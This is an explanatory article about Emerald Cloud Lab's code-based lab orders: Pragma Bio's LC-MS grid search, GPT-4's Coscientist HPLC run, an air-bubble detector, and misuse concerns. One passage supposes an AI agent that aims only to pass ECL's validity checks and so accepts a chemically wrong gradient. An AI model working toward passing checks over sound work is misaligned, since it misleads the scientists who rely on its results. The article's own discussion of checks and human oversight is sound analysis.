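Emerald Cloud Lab's *The Code of Science* argues that written protocols are too static for fast, collaborative research and that code suits it better. In practice, a chemist can rerun an old order, compare two orders line by line to see what changed, and have software check a new one before it uses any sample. Code can also generate orders in bulk. This illustrative script plans the same HPLC measurement at three column temperatures and two flow rates:

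```
Table[
  ExperimentHPLC[
    Object[Sample, "Sample 1"],
    ColumnTemperature -> temperature,
    FlowRate -> rate
  ],
  {temperature, {30 Celsius, 40 Celsius, 50 Celsius}},
  {rate, {0.5 Milliliter/Minute, 1 Milliliter/Minute}}
]
```

Table is a Wolfram Language command that repeats an expression for every combination of the listed values, so the script creates 3 × 2 = 6 protocols. With ten temperatures it would create 20. Typing the extra temperatures takes seconds, but each run still needs sample, solvent and instrument time. A mistake in the script would affect all 20 runs.

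Rerunning the same text doesn't always repeat the same experiment. If ECL revises one of the rules behind Automatic, the same short order could run on a different column next year. The chemist can avoid this by copying the final settings from the old protocol's record. Other ambiguities are harder to remove. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to incubate something for 24 hours. The 24 hours could start when the software sends the command or when the temperature settles, and one incubator manual recommends waiting at least two hours after the display reaches the target temperature. Two labs could therefore run identical code under different conditions.

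### Pragma's library of methods

Pragma Bio, a company with 14 employees, studies natural products (compounds made by living things). According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *Cloud Case*, Pragma keeps its laboratory methods as a searchable library of SLL code that it owns and can rerun.

Pragma gets its results out of ECL in two ways. Notebooks running on Manifold, ECL's cloud computing service, post data to Pragma's own databases. Pragma's programs also regularly query Constellation, ECL's database, through the Constellation Python SDK. Both supply data to a dashboard in Pragma's office that shows how many protocols are running and how long they take, alongside figures such as website traffic.

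Pragma's largest project in the case study was an LC-MS method for detecting a varied set of natural products. The team used a grid search, which tries every combination of chosen settings, as the script above does. They made over 700 injections in 19 experiments, tested hundreds of combinations of temperature, pressure and voltage, and estimated how much each setting mattered. Emerald Cloud Lab gives these figures for all of Pragma's liquid chromatography and mass spectrometry in the first quarter of 2024:

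| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Samples | 1,208 |
| Technician time at ECL | About 578 hours |
| Time Pragma's staff spent writing code | 18 hours |
| Coding time per protocol | About 1 hour 5 minutes |

ECL divides 578 hours of experimental work by 18 hours of Pragma's staff time and reports a 32-fold increase in work per staff hour. But the 578 hours are also human labour, at about 29 minutes per sample. Pragma's staff did less bench work mainly because ECL's staff did it for them. The 18 hours cover only writing code, not the time Pragma spent interpreting the data.

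The figures are also rough. At 1 hour 5 minutes each, about 17 protocols fit into 18 hours, fewer than the 19 experiments in the LC-MS project. ECL estimates that the instruments would have cost Pragma nearly a million dollars, but it doesn't give the price of Pragma's subscription, so the saving is unknown.

### Coscientist's caffeine run

Shortly before Pragma's project, in December 2023, a research team published a test of whether a language model could write SLL. Their system was called Coscientist. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes it as a combination of language models with web and documentation search, code execution and laboratory automation. Its planner was GPT-4, an OpenAI model that didn't know SLL, so the developers gave it ECL's documentation. They ran three tests:

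| Task | Material supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a function | A guide to ECL's experiment functions | The system found suitable functions in every case |
| Write the code | The chosen function's documentation, which a separate GPT-4 model summarised | The system wrote an HPLC order that ran at ECL |
| Find materials | A catalogue of 1,110 sample Models | A search term such as "Acetonitrile" returned all the relevant samples |

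The last task was the easiest, since an ordinary catalogue search could do much the same. The second task led to a real experiment on a caffeine standard, for which ECL's software chose the column, solvents and gradient. During the run, an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample.

GPT-4 chose the right command and wrote an order that the lab could run, but ECL's default rules determined most of the chemistry. Those defaults help anyone who needs a routine measurement and doesn't know which column to pick, but the result isn't evidence that GPT-4 could design a separation. The developers wrote that improving the result would take further experiments, with web searches to help choose the column, solvents and gradient. GPT-4 is also long outdated, so the test gives little evidence of what current models could do.

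The bubble was a physical fault, so checking the code would probably not have prevented it. The developers cited it as a reason to automate quality control in cloud labs. One author worked for ECL and another later joined its advisory board, so they were not entirely independent of the company.

### Detecting air bubbles

ECL now has an automatic detector for air bubbles. *Machine learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the cloud laboratory* (Gusev, Kline and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works but doesn't link it to the caffeine run. Air in an HPLC instrument can shift a peak, distort it or make it disappear. It also disturbs the pressure in a characteristic pattern, which the detector detects.

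The team began with about 25,000 past runs, 93 of which an expert had marked as affected by bubbles. They trained a model on those 93 and a selection of normal runs, then asked the expert to label runs that the model flagged or was unsure about. Repeating this gave them 700 affected runs for training the final version.

On 967 new runs, the detector agreed with an expert 96 percent of the time, so it misclassified about 39. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed bubbles and false alarms, was 0.92. These scores imply that about a quarter of the runs had bubbles, whereas the team had estimated 1 percent. Most of the bubbles may have done little harm. Gusev and colleagues write that, more than 90 percent of the time, bubbles do not appreciably affect the results measured in ECL's qualification tests.

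The detector also drew attention to one of eight instruments, which turned out to have faulty valves. The instrument's bubble scores improved after ECL replaced the valves. The authors suggest that the detector is more sensitive to such problems than the weekly or monthly qualification tests, but their evidence is a single repair. Five of the seven authors work for ECL and its former parent, Emerald Therapeutics.

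The software calculates a bubble score once a run's data reach Constellation, which is too late to save the run. Automatic repeats of affected runs are planned but not yet available. Even a late warning is useful if a program uses each result to choose the next experiment, because one false signal could misdirect it for several rounds. But if a purification has used up the whole sample, there may be none left for a repeat.

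### AI agents and SLL since 2023

Pragma has built its own AI tool for SLL. A user describes an LC-MS method in ordinary prose, and a language model turns the description into code for ExperimentLCMS. Emerald Cloud Lab shows one example, which Pragma submitted from a Command Center notebook and ran successfully. The company doesn't report a success rate.

Emerald Cloud Lab's undated post *Cloud Labs + AI* describes assistants based on language models that would help scientists try an idea in simulation before running it in the lab. The post names no product. As of December 2026, ECL doesn't seem to have released an interface designed for AI agents, and nobody seems to have published an account of an agent using SLL in 2025 or 2026. Private use would be hard to detect from outside, since a customer can paste code from any AI model into a notebook.

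Many of the parts an agent would need already exist. It could read the help pages, write an order, run the validity function and revise the order until it passes. Coscientist made a similar correction on an Opentrons liquid-handling robot. Its code contained the wrong name for a command, so it consulted the documentation and wrote a version that worked. However, an agent that aimed only to pass ECL's checks would accept the backwards gradient in the purification example, because every setting in it is valid.

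An agent also needs to know SLL. Yang and colleagues point out that little training data exists for instrument makers' control languages, and SLL probably has the same problem to a lesser degree. Newer models may have more to learn from, including ECL's help pages, the source code ECL opened in 2023 and the 2026 guide by Frezza and Kleinbaum.

### Other ways to describe an experiment

Other laboratories are building agents around their own equipment. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government lab, presents AutoLabs in *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026). AutoLabs translates a scientist's goals into a robot's language.

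Some designs put a structured description between the scientist's request and the machine code. In *Quantitative control and recording of materials-synthesis processes using an automated experimentation platform* (2026), an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash writes each experiment in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The description lists the devices, order of operations, settings, waiting times and measurement conditions. The fixed format makes the agent's output more consistent and lets software check it before anything runs.

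Yang and colleagues propose a declarative system, in which the user or agent describes the experiment and software works out the device commands. In imperative code, the programmer writes those commands in order. For example, an imperative script might run a pump by sending it a string of bytes. In the declarative system, the user writes `pump_2.dispense` with a flow rate and a volume, and the software produces the bytes.

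Yang and colleagues classify ECL's Wolfram Language interface as imperative. This is only partly right. A list of unit operations does prescribe steps, but a short HPLC order names a sample and leaves the pump and valve commands to ECL. A clearer difference is that they want the same description to work in different laboratories. The two systems also differ in their checks:

| | SLL at ECL | Experiment-as-Code |
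|---|---|---|
| The user specifies | Samples, an experiment and any settings to change from the defaults | Devices, operations, settings and dependencies between steps |
| Checks before the run | Allowed values, conflicts between settings, sample records and instrument limits | Allowed values, device capabilities, the order of steps and safety limits |
| Checks during or after the run | For HPLC, a bubble score after the data arrive | Device availability, calibration and live readings, with the option to pause, abort or recover |

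For example, the proposed software would allow a command to heat something to 80 degrees Celsius only if the heater was free, could safely reach that temperature and had a valid calibration. ECL may make similar checks in Engine, the software that runs its laboratory, but its help pages on writing orders mostly describe checks made before an order is submitted.

So far, the evidence for Experiment-as-Code is one small trial. In an automated battery lab at the University of Michigan, the team used it to measure the conductivity of lithium sulfate solutions at six concentrations, and the results agreed with earlier studies. The lab's old software would also have measured density and viscosity, which the team didn't need. The new description left those measurements out, which the team says saved time and material, though it doesn't say how much. The team wrote the description itself and didn't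 report running it in a second lab or introducing faults to test the safety checks.

### Dependence on one company

A customer with years of methods in SLL may find it hard to leave ECL, and there are few other cloud labs to move to. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an undated forum post, counts only a handful of commercial ones and lists ECL, Strateos and Ginkgo Bioworks as the main ones. Customers also depend on Wolfram Research and Amazon, because ECL uses their services and Emerald Cloud Lab's *Legal* requires customers to comply with both companies' terms.

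ECL could reply that it opened SLL's source code in August 2023. According to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Emerald Cloud Lab makes Symbolic Lab Language open source for research*, Frezza hoped that entrepreneurs would use the language to create new protocols and add capabilities. But the release was "for research use", and the article doesn't specify a licence. A research-only licence wouldn't meet the usual definition of open source, which rules out restrictions on what the software is used for. A company would need to check the licence before building a product on the code.

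It is also unclear how much of SLL works without ECL. Other labs could study the rules for choosing a column and perhaps adapt them. But running an order also takes a database with the right records, as well as instruments, staff and software to direct them. Without these, the code Pragma owns is only an exact written description of its methods. Many labs don't have even that, and a chemist elsewhere could translate it by hand.

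Carnegie Mellon's cloud lab, which ECL was building, may be the easiest place to move SLL code to. HPLC experiments have run there, and *On-the-fly anomaly detection in autonomous HPLC experimentation at CMU Cloud Lab* (Gusev) describes checking them for air bubbles.

### Improvised and custom work

A chemist at the bench can stop when a solution unexpectedly turns cloudy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the value of being at the instrument to spot something odd and change course. A cloud lab user has to anticipate such problems in the order or find out about them later from the data.

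ECL replies in part that customers keep control of the design. Pragma chose ECL over a contract research organisation, which runs experiments for a fee, because it wanted to make the scientific decisions itself. SLL users can also combine unit operations in new ways and ask for manual steps. This gives them a lot of freedom with procedures that ECL already supports, but a technique with no SLL function would need new code and perhaps new equipment.

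Pragma's LC-MS project suited a code interface well because it repeated one kind of measurement hundreds of times with different settings. We can't infer from this project how well the system would work for someone still figuring out what to measure.

### Safety and misuse

Kleinbaum says ECL's software runs thousands of checks before an experiment. Checks on settings and instruments can help protect staff and equipment, as can the hazard information in ECL's records, but neither can show why a customer wants the result.

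The same limit applies to Experiment-as-Code. Yang and colleagues want their system to guard against malicious users as well as users who make mistakes, but the checks they describe concern devices and laboratory conditions. A harmful project could pass those checks if each step was safe to carry out.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that cloud labs pose challenges for export controls, as part of a wider concern about the spread of chemical and biological weapons. These controls traditionally apply to goods and technical knowledge that cross borders, but a cloud lab customer can use equipment in another country without importing it.

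To judge a customer's purpose, a lab would need to consider who they are, which materials they want and how their orders fit together. ECL's technical documentation doesn't make clear whether or how the company does this. Its operators handle the materials, but they may learn little about a customer's project from the checklist for one protocol.

AI agents make this harder. King warns that AI scientists could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. Coscientist's developers included a brief study of possible misuse in their work. If an agent writes the orders, even a trustworthy customer may not know what each one is for. A lab could require a person to approve every order, but reviewing hundreds would reduce the speed that makes agents attractive.
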